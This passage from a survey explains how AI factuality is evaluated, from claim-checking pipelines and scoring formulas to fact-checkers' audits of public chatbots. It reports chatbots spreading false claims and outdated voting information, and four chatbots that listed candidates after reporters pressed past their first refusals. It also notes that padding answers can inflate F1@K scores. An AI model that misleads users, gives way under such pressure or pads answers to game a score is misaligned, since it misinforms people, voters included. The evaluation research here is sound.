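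SAFE and FActScore try to verify nearly everything in an answer. This works for biographies, but answers that contain advice or opinions yield many claims that no search can settle. Song, Kim and Iyyer designed VeriScore (2024) to extract only verifiable claims. It processes each sentence together with its neighbours so that it can produce self-contained claims in a single pass. In a doctoral thesis, *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, Song reports that human annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of extracted claims to those of FActScore and SAFE in 93% of cases. This is little evidence of whether the verdicts were right. For the verdicts, Song cites close agreement with GPT-4, which is another grader. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues object that a fixed window of neighbouring sentences can miss context from further back, and they return to extracting and rewriting claims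 in separate steps.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

Factual precision alone rewards short answers. A model that writes one safe sentence about a person gets 100%. Wei and colleagues therefore added a recall term, which is full once an answer contains K supported claims, and combined the two. For an answer with S supported claims out of T:

precision = S / T

recall = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

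With K = 20, three answers to the same question would score as follows:

| Answer | Supported claims (S) | All claims (T) | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 12 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The same with ten true but irrelevant claims added | 22 | 30 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| A single true claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The padded answer scores much higher than the original, even though it is no more useful and contains the same eight unsupported claims. A relevance filter would remove the ten added claims if the grader recognised them as irrelevant.

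When S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K). This has the same form as the harmonic mean in SimpleQA Verified, so here too adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. That threshold is 30% for the original answer, so a model could raise its expected score by adding claims that are more likely to be unsupported than supported. Once the answer has K supported claims, only precision affects the score, and another claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim so far.

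The choice of K is largely arbitrary. Wei and colleagues reported results for K = 64, the median number of claims in the answers they collected, and for K = 178, the maximum. With K = 64 the original answer above scores 0.29 instead of 0.60. (Amatya and colleagues measured what a change of K does to the scores of real models.)

Recall in this formula also measures quantity rather than coverage, so an answer about the causes of a war can reach K without mentioning the main one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shows that checking only the claims an answer makes can miss most omissions. Zhang gave graders a question, a reference answer, and either a copy of the reference or an answer with only half of its content. In one dataset, when GPT-4.1 had to split the answer into claims and check each one, it recognised 16% of the half answers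 as incomplete, because the claims they made were right. When it had to split the reference instead and look for each part in the answer, it recognised 87%. This test used a strict standard of completeness. On 60 cases that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, splitting the answer worked better than reading it as a whole. An evaluator that relies on web search has no reference answer to split, so it needs a substitute like K.

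### SAFE against crowd workers

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on about 16,000 claims from roughly 500 FActScore biographies that already had human labels. SAFE gave the same label as the annotators on 72% of the claims. Wei and colleagues picked 100 of the disagreements at random and researched each claim themselves, with access to the whole web. They found SAFE right in 76 cases, the annotators right in 19 and neither right in five. SAFE cost $0.19 per biography, compared with $4 for the annotators. They concluded that language models can outperform crowdsourced human annotators, and an early version of the paper called the performance "superhuman".

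If the 100 cases are typical of the disagreements, the annotators alone were right on about 5% of all claims, and SAFE alone on about 21%. The annotators' accuracy was then at most 77%, and SAFE's at most 93%. These limits assume that every label they shared was correct, which was not checked because the adjudication covered only the disagreements.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that beating an underpaid crowd worker is not the same as beating a professional fact-checker. The difference in pay supports his objection. The annotators earned $4 for a biography with about 32 claims, or some 12 cents per claim, while Niwa and colleagues paid their professionals $7.50. Song also compared experts with crowd workers on long answers in seven fields, including history, economics and biology, and found that crowd workers often missed factual errors that the experts reliably caught.

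The annotators had compared the claims with Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. If a newspaper confirms a claim that Wikipedia omits, an annotator who marked it "not supported" followed the instructions correctly, but an adjudicator with web access would side with SAFE. SAFE's designers also served as the adjudicators.

SAFE did less well when compared with better-prepared people. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours because they had to read the papers first. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the cited source supported the claim, and SAFE agreed with their consensus 81.8% of the time. The sample is small and the material technical, but the safest reading of the original result is that SAFE beats cheap annotation on well-documented subjects.

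### Different splits, different scores

The same sentence can get very different scores depending on how finely the evaluator splits it. Suppose an answer reads, "The Calder Street Library, a brick building by Ida Renn, opened in 1913", and the evidence confirms everything except the year. The sentence scores zero if it is checked as a single claim, but two out of three if the material, the architect and the opening year are checked separately.

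| How the evaluator splits the sentence | Supported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Renn designed it; it opened in 1913 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| It is a library; it is a building; it is made of brick; Renn designed it; it opened in 1913 | 4 of 5 | 80% |

Huang (2025) makes this point in *DecMetrics* and adds that a model that rewrites claims can change their content. For example, if it corrects a false birth date while splitting a biography into claims, the score won't reflect the error.

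Huang proposes three measures of how well a text is split into claims. Completeness is the probability, according to a trained classifier, that the extracted claims together imply the original text. Correctness is the share of extracted claims that the original text implies. To measure redundancy, Huang groups claims with the same meaning into clusters and calculates the entropy, −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of claims in cluster C. Four distinct claims score log 4, or about 1.39, and four paraphrases of one claim score zero. An evaluator that returns the text unsplit scores perfectly on completeness and correctness but zero on entropy. The classifier's reliability is doubtful. It was 99% accurate on artificial examples like those it had trained on, but only 72% accurate on MultiNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, where four off-the-shelf models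 scored between 81% and 94%.

Evaluators extract different claims from the same answers. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the evaluators' lists of claims with lists that people had extracted. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, SAFE scored 57, VeriScore 47 and FActScore 31. The matching relied on similar wording, so some of the shortfall comes from paraphrase. Still, there is little reason to expect 80% precision from one evaluator to mean the same as 80% from another. For this reason, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave all the evaluators they compared the same claims. This tests searching and grading fairly but leaves out extraction, where many of the differences arise.

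Some material cannot be split into separate claims. For computer code, Fan and colleagues have the grader read the whole answer, because a grader who sees only the line that uses a function may think the function is made up, even when the answer defines it elsewhere. Medical answers pose different difficulties, because a claim may hold only for certain patients.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences into claims where it can. Its evaluator finds the entities in a sentence and links those connected by a checkable fact. For example, "A discovered B in 1970" links A and B. If the links join all the entities and no two are more than three links apart, the grader judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks each link separately and turns only the unresolved parts into new claims, for which it searches again. In tests on 5,020 sentences from 380 model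 answers, the paper reports that the method was efficient and had the best average results across five grading models. Its scores per sentence are not comparable with scores per claim, because a single wrong year fails the whole sentence.

### True claims that find no support

A true claim can fail because the grader reads only excerpts. Fan and colleagues point out that the passage needed to settle a claim may be in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long document, where SAFE will not find it. They add that an ambiguous excerpt can lead SAFE to accept a false claim.

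Even a search that reads whole pages depends on what people have written, and Wikipedia and the open web cover film stars and large countries far better than local officials or specialised trades. Song concedes that VeriScore works best on the kind of claims found in Wikipedia, and therefore built a harder test from non-fiction books on history and politics, where a checker must combine scattered evidence. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that browses many pages before it answers, sorted only 64% of those claims correctly into three classes. So when a model's biographies of obscure people score lower than those of famous people, some of the difference may come from gaps in the evidence rather than from the model.

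Wei and colleagues reply that they label claims as "supported" or "not supported" by Google's results, not as true or false, and argue that no other widely available source covers as much. Those labels fairly describe what SAFE measures, but readers may still mistake the resulting number for a rate of false statements.

VERIFY, the evaluator that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built, has a third label. Its grader, Meta's Llama 3 70B, refines the search query over five rounds and marks a claim as undecidable if the evidence settles it neither way. They then calculate a hallucination score:

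H = (U + αD) / √V

Here U is the number of unsupported claims, D the number of undecidable ones and V the number of all verifiable claims. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, so an undecidable claim counts less than an unsupported one. If α is 0.5, an answer with 20 verifiable claims, of which three are unsupported and four undecidable, scores (3 + 2) / √20 ≈ 1.12. Dividing by the square root of V dilutes errors in long answers less than dividing by V would, but it also means that H is not a rate, so an answer twice as long with the same proportion of errors scores higher, at 1.58.

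To test VERIFY, pairs of annotators used Google Search to help them label 4,467 pieces of model answers. The correlation between VERIFY's results and theirs was 0.97 for factual claims and 0.73 for non-factual ones, higher than for the other evaluators. The 0.73 matters more because VERIFY is meant to find errors. These correlations show only that the two sets of results rise and fall together, so VERIFY and the annotators may have rejected different claims.

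Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used VERIFY to build FactBench, a set of 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They grouped 294,333 distinct prompts by topic and discarded the 48.5% that fit no group. From the rest, they selected prompts that called for checkable answers and seemed useful to many people, then kept those whose original answers had the highest hallucination scores. GPT-4o's factual precision was 76% on the hardest prompts and 92% on the easiest. Llama 3.1 405B did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 70B at every level of difficulty.

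These prompts are more realistic than LongFact's, but selecting them by hallucination score causes a problem that also arises with answer keys. A prompt can score high because the model made things up or because VERIFY found little evidence for true statements, and the selection favours both kinds of prompt. Discarding the prompts that fitted no topic has the opposite effect, because it removes niche requests, where models are likely to make more mistakes and searches are likely to find less evidence.

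### Cheaper verifiers

Searching separately for every claim is slow and wasteful. When Zheng and colleagues ran the older evaluators, SAFE made about 107 searches per answer. Searches for related claims often returned the same pages, so 24% to 67% of the links an evaluator retrieved for an answer were repeats.

VeriFastScore (Rajendhran and colleagues, 2025) searches for evidence sentence by sentence and passes all of it to one small model, which extracts and judges the claims together. Rajendhran and colleagues report that it runs 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore and that the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for models' averages. However, they trained it on VeriScore's output, so the correlations show how well it imitates VeriScore, including its mistakes. FaStFact (Wan and colleagues, 2025) extracts claims from larger chunks of text, skips the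 search when the model is confident of a verdict, and reads whole web pages for the remaining claims.

Zheng and colleagues developed EAVer, in which one model controls the whole process. The model groups claims about the same person or event and judges a group without searching if it is confident about every claim in it. Otherwise it searches, writes a short memo of what it found, and uses the memo for the rest of the group. To train the model, Zheng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 produce 1,447 worked examples from claims with known labels.

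The table gives their results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of model answers with human labels. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for supported claims and one for unsupported claims. Like Cohen's kappa, it accounts for one label being more common than the other. If 90% of claims are supported, a grader that marks every claim as supported has a macro-F1 of only 47. The number of searches is averaged over FaStFact-Bench and a second test set.

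| Evaluator | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Share of unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |

EAVer needs a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore and has the best macro-F1, but it accepts more than a third of the claims that people marked as unsupported. Claude Opus 4.8 did better from memory than all four older pipelines did with search. A strong grader seems to matter at least as much as more searching. The comparison is imperfect, though, because labels are scored only for claims that match the human list, so each evaluator is scored on a somewhat different set of claims. Also, a confident grader that skips the search checks claims against its own memory, which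 may contain the same errors as the model it is checking.

If unsupported claims are rare, the 50% for VeriScore is compatible with the result from Amatya and colleagues, whose annotators confirmed nearly all the claims it accepted. Suppose the evidence supports 90 of 100 claims, and a checker accepts 87 of those and five of the other ten. Then about 95% of the claims it accepts are supported, even though it accepts half of the unsupported ones.

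### HalluHard and cited sources

Some of the older tests leave newer models little room to improve. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart of seven of its models from 2024 and 2025, error rates run from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts and from 3.7% to 37.7% on the FActScore biographies, which shows how much the choice of prompts matters. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* charts five models that could search the web, and none had an error rate above 6% on either test.

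Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even for models with web access. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Outside programming, the model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist, is cited with wrong details, or does not support what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper but describes its questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires answers that don't change.

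The evaluator fetches the full text of sources, including PDF files, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It searches for up to five rounds, stopping when the grader has enough evidence. Claims that are still undecided go to an agent that can browse the web. On the claims the two students had labelled, the evaluator agreed with them on 87.9% of verdicts about content, compared with 81.8% for SAFE and 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search. Its lead over SAFE is seven or eight claims. The evaluator cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model.

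The results below, from February 2026, are the percentages of claims that were hallucinations. For programming, they are the percentages of answers with at least one error such as an invented package or function. Both models now have successors.

| Model | Law | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
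| The same with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped a great deal with research papers and medical guidelines. It had no measurable effect for GPT-5.2 in law or Claude Opus 4.5 in programming, where the small increases could be due to chance.

These percentages count true claims with wrong citations as hallucinations, so they are not rates of false statements. A model without web access has to cite from memory. This and the more specialised questions help explain why GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 65% here, when models in the GPT-5 family got down to about 1% on LongFact without web access. The percentages also leave out false statements without a citation, because the evaluator extracts only claims that come with one.

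Search prevents most invented references. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5. But even with search, the cited source did not support 52% of GPT-5.2's claims and 30% of Claude's. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and that GPT cited more research papers while Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages. Claude's lower rate may therefore come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, not just from reading them more carefully.

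In the domains that require citations, later answers in a conversation had more hallucinations than earlier ones. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in a later one, which suggests that the models build on their own mistakes. In programming, later answers had fewer hallucinations, because the follow-up questions narrowed the task to fixing a particular function or handling a special case.

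Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and about ones they had invented. Models declined to answer more often when the work did not exist, and made more things up when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title does not appear in the training data, while an obscure one appears just enough to encourage a guess.

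## Audits of public chatbots by fact-checkers and others

Auditors question a public chatbot, usually with web search on, and compare its replies with answers they have checked themselves. They can ask about a deadline that moved last week or a rumour that started yesterday, which a fixed answer key cannot cover. The work is slow, so samples are often small.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives the first results. Full Fact's staff annotated the repeated replies to 22 questions by hand, using a benchmark answer to each question as the reference. The questions ranged from simple factual queries to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

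The annotators applied five criteria. Factuality means that the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly. Transparency means that the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty. Timeliness means that the reply is current and that the chatbot recognises when its information may be out of date. Consistency means that the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings. Civic responsibility means that the chatbot is balanced on democratically important questions and does not amplify misinformation. The criteria overlap. For example, an outdated figure presented as current fails on both timeliness and factuality.

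The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. A recurring fault was presenting old information as current or missing a policy change, which matters most when people ask about their rights or benefits. Several chatbots also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, NHS prescriptions carry a charge in England but are free in Scotland, so a reply that states the charge without naming a country misinforms a reader in Scotland. An automatic claim checker might accept that reply because many web pages confirm the charge. Full Fact found few clear failures of consistency, but in one a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

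Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that the benchmark tested five models. Asking five models 22 questions on each of 70 days would produce 7,700 replies, but these are much less informative than replies to 7,700 different questions, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong one day will often get it wrong the next. The estimate of how often chatbots err in general therefore rests on 22 questions. Repeating the questions is useful for finding unstable answers. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 80% of days, an auditor who asks once has an 80% chance of missing the problem.

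### The broadcasters' study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a much larger sample. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and the organisers did not choose them for difficulty. In all, 271 journalists scored 2,709 replies without being told which assistant had written them.

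For each criterion, the journalists reported no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support and replies with no sources. The journalists also looked for altered quotations, opinion presented as fact, slanted wording attributed to their own organisation, and missing context.

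Overall, 45% of the replies had at least one significant issue. The next table breaks this down, with the last four columns calculated from the EBU's published counts. The quotation column covers only replies that contained quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Factual accuracy | Quotations | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 11% | 24% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 4% | 15% | 23% |
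| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 20% | 72% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 11% | 15% | 10% |

Gemini has by far the worst overall figure, 76%, but the best figure for factual accuracy, so reading the 76% as a rate of false answers would rank the assistants wrongly. Poor sourcing can still do harm. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as evidence and linked to an unrelated video from another publisher.

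The test conditions differed from ordinary use. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks. Some questions also called for judgement more than fact. Of the replies to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", 40% had significant issues other than sourcing, compared with 9% of replies to a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

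Coordinators at each broadcaster checked all the significant ratings, which removes false alarms better than it finds errors that a journalist overlooked. Journalists reported that working through one reply could take several hours, so they may well have overlooked some. The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, since they use the report to call for more control over how AI companies use their content. Hiding the assistants' names makes the comparison between them fairer but does not remove a general bias against AI.

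The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and on its own questions the share of replies with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Chatbots did better in later tests of single facts. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 questions from same-day BBC stories in February 2026. The best of six chatbots answered over 90% correctly when given a list of options, and 11% to 13% fewer when they had to write the answer themselves. These results are compatible with the EBU's because Suzgun and colleagues tested newer models and checked one fact per question, while the EBU's journalists could object to anything in a reply.

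### False claims in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests how chatbots respond to ten false claims then circulating online. According to TechBriefly (2025), the three types of prompt include neutral questions and leading questions that assume the claim is true. NewsGuard's analysts label each reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation, according to the company's *AI False Claims Monitor*. A reply that repeats the claim with only a warning to be cautious still counts as misinformation.

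A NewsGuard announcement, quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, compares chatbot replies from August 2024 and August 2025. The share containing misinformation almost doubled, while non-responses disappeared. Each reply is labeled as misinformation, a non-response, or a debunk, so the share of debunks can be calculated from the other two.

| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 |
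|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 18% | 35% |
| Non-response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunk | 51% | 65% |
| Misinformation, as a share of replies that took a position | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots repeated more false claims and also refuted more of them, because they had stopped declining to answer. An earlier NewsGuard report, *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), counted both refusals and repeated false claims as failures. By that standard, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. The same replies can therefore be rated as worse or better, depending on how harmful a refusal is. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to updates that made chatbots answer more prompts and gave them web access.

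In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a rate of just over 28% for 11 chatbots. This may not be a real improvement on the 35%, because the ten claims change each time and some falsehoods are harder to spot than others. Because all the claims are false, a chatbot that called every claim false would get a perfect score. The rates therefore measure how chatbots handle current falsehoods, partly when the prompt pushes them towards a wrong answer, and are a poor guide to how they handle ordinary questions. They also seldom help anyone choose a chatbot, because NewsGuard generally withholds individual scores, although it published them for the August 2025 audit. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this policy on the ground that the problem is industry-wide.

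### Voting rules before the US midterms

Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a test of how chatbots answer voters' questions. Its founder summarizes the results in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers at the consultancy Dewey Digital took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

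In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained a factual error or outdated information. These included the 5.9% of answers that could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Gardner does not give the sample size or scoring method, so the margin of error is unclear.

The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the US broadcaster NPR.

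Anthropic objected that the researchers had partly used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Programmers use this interface to build Claude into their own software, and it can lack instructions that Anthropic gives Claude on its own website. The nonprofit answered that it had compared replies from the interface and the website and found them similar. That would meet the objection, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot check its size or criteria. Anthropic had also recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve replies to requests for voting advice, so the website's replies could come to differ from the interface's.

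In an earlier dispute in 2024, Meta called the findings of another election test "meaningless" because they did not exactly mirror what users experience (Fortune, 2024). Errors in the developer interface still matter to people who use products built on it, but they are weak evidence about the developer's own chatbot. Auditors could check whether the two give different answers by putting the same sample of questions to both and publishing the paired replies.

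Refusals were also common, especially in Spanish. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A rate based only on wrong answers would make such a chatbot look safe, even though it often fails to answer voters' questions.

NPR also tried to get five chatbots to recommend candidates. All declined at first, but four produced lists after reporters pressed them further or said that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI objected that this was not how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that in one week in September, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Auditors can estimate how often a chatbot fails on a given question, but only the developer has the data to tell how often people ask it.

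### Developers' figures from user conversations

Developers can draw their test questions from what people ask chatbots. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), OpenAI chose prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and let its models search the web. A grader with web access then extracted the factual claims from each reply and marked the errors. For GPT-5 with reasoning, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of replies contained at least one major error. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

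Human raters agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the raters did. Google DeepMind made a similar argument for SAFE, and in both cases the people who settled the disagreements worked for the developer. Agreement of 75% is also unimpressive if most of the claims were correct, because a grader that accepted every claim could then have agreed with the raters more often. The large difference between GPT-5 and o3 is easier to trust than either model's error rate, because the same grader marked both models.

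The error rates in the newer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* come from flagged conversations, so they cannot be compared with those for GPT-5. They are useful for checking whether a new model repeats its predecessors' mistakes. To estimate how often users encounter errors, the developer would need a random sample of conversations. Outside auditors would need a way to check the grading without seeing private messages.

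### How far fact-checkers agree with each other

An audit treats its scorers' verdicts as the truth, so it matters whether another organisation would have reached the same verdicts. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations, had examined. After the researchers adjusted for minor differences in rating, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated "half true" or "mostly false".

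These findings fit together, since the first study set aside small differences in rating and the second found most of the disagreement among just such ratings. An invented quotation or a faked photograph makes a solid test item. For a politician's selective use of a statistic, the "correct" verdict may depend on which organisation checked it. NewsGuard avoids much of this problem by choosing provably false claims, but its audits then leave out the misleading half-truths that are hardest to judge. (Clinicians who judge medical answers also disagree.)

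Auditors who reduce a graded verdict to true or false must also decide how to classify the middle ratings. For example, a fact-checker might rate 25 of 100 claims as true or mostly true, 20 as half true, and 55 as mostly false or worse. A chatbot that calls the half-true claims true and agrees with the fact-checker on the rest would score 100% if the auditor counts "half true" as true, but 80% if the auditor counts it as false. Dropping the half-true claims would also give the chatbot 100%, but would remove the hardest part of the test.

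Predicting a fact-checker's verdict is much harder when all the grades are kept. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna, in which 15 models had to predict PolitiFact's verdicts on more than 6,000 claims, choosing among six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The average macro-F1, here the mean of the F1 scores for the six labels, was 0.27, while random guessing with each label equally likely would score at most about 0.17. Some of the errors must come from choosing a neighbouring label, which a human fact-checker might also have done.

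### When a chatbot finds the published verdict

DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, and the macro-F1 rose to 0.90. This shows that the models can apply a fact-checker's reasoning when given it, which is much easier than checking a claim from scratch. Ordinary web search helped only moderately, although the articles were online. A chatbot with search may not find the published verdict, so its score on old claims reflects both how well it checks claims and how well it finds existing fact-checks.

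In a five-month trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online, then asked again after publishing its verdicts on them. It recorded 39 major errors. Some chatbots later corrected themselves and cited Full Fact, but others gave misinformation even after publication.

Replies collected before Full Fact publishes its article are a better test of whether a chatbot can assess a new rumour, unless another organisation has already debunked it. Replies collected afterwards show whether users benefit from fact-checkers' work, since a correct answer is useful to them wherever the chatbot found it. But if a chatbot relies on Full Fact's article and Full Fact scores the reply against that same article, a reply that repeats a mistake in the article would be marked correct.

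NewsGuard reduces the problem by testing claims while they are still spreading. Full Fact's daily benchmark may become more exposed to it, because the charity has published its questions and benchmark answers and plans further reports over the next year. Outsiders can now challenge those answers, but a chatbot with search can also find them. If scores on these 22 questions improve, Full Fact will need unpublished questions on similar topics to tell whether the chatbots have improved more generally.

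### Changing products and different scales

Companies can change their chatbots during an audit or before its results are published. Around 2 February 2026, during the study described in States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search feature began replacing written summaries with lists of links, more noticeably for election questions than for others. Replies from before and after that date came, in effect, from two different products. The free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o by default when the EBU tested it, but OpenAI had replaced that model with a version of GPT-5 by the time the EBU published its report in October 2025.

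Auditors also use such different definitions of failure that their headline figures cannot be compared. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. The answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Other audits show a similar gap when one counts only factual errors:

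| Answers | Broader definition of failure | Factual errors only |
|---|---|---|
| News questions, EBU | 81% with any issue | 17% with a significant inaccuracy |
| Election questions, Bloomberg Government on Forum AI | 90% failing on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% with at least one factual error |
| Election questions, Gardner | 10.9% with a clear error or misleading claim | 5.1% with a clear factual error |

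Even the last column mixes different standards, since the EBU's figure leaves out minor inaccuracies and Forum AI's counts any factual error. Good sourcing doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude had the best average source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim. Gemini's result in the EBU study was roughly the reverse.

Few audits compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard that did so, using falsehoods spread by foreign states. Chatbots mostly pushed back against the false narratives and did better than traditional search results, while the AI summaries shown above search results did worse. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that British participants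 who researched political topics with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as those who used a search engine. A chatbot can improve people's knowledge on average and still make serious errors on particular questions, such as a registration deadline, where one wrong answer can keep someone from voting.

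## Graders compared with human judgement and with each other

Researchers test how much a score depends on the grader by grading the same answers with different graders, or with a grader and people. Any difference between the scores then comes from the grading.

### Hallucination detectors and word overlap

A hallucination detector estimates whether a model's answer is wrong without looking anything up. Some detectors measure how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and others sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they vary. To test a detector, researchers need answers already labelled as right or wrong. Many took these labels from ROUGE, a measure of word overlap designed for evaluating summaries.

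*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) investigates how this affected the results. ROUGE-L, the version in question, looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference, with or without other words in between. The score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + m)

where L is the length of that sequence, n the length of the answer and m the length of the reference, all in words. The usual rule labels an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. Suppose the reference answer for the opening date of the Calder Street Library is "12 May 1931". The rule can then fail in both directions:

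| Answer | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1931 | 1.00 | Correct |
| 12 May 1913 | 0.67 | Correct |
| According to town records, the Calder Street Library first opened its doors to the public on 12 May 1931 | 0.27 | Hallucination |

Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from three standard datasets. The researchers ran six detectors on the answers and calculated each detector's AUROC twice, once with labels from ROUGE and once with labels from GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

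| Detector | What it measures | Llama: ROUGE labels | Llama: grader labels | Mistral: ROUGE labels | Mistral: grader labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | The same for several answers, adjusted for length | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | How much several answers differ in meaning | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
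| Eigenscore | How much the model's internal states differ between answers | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
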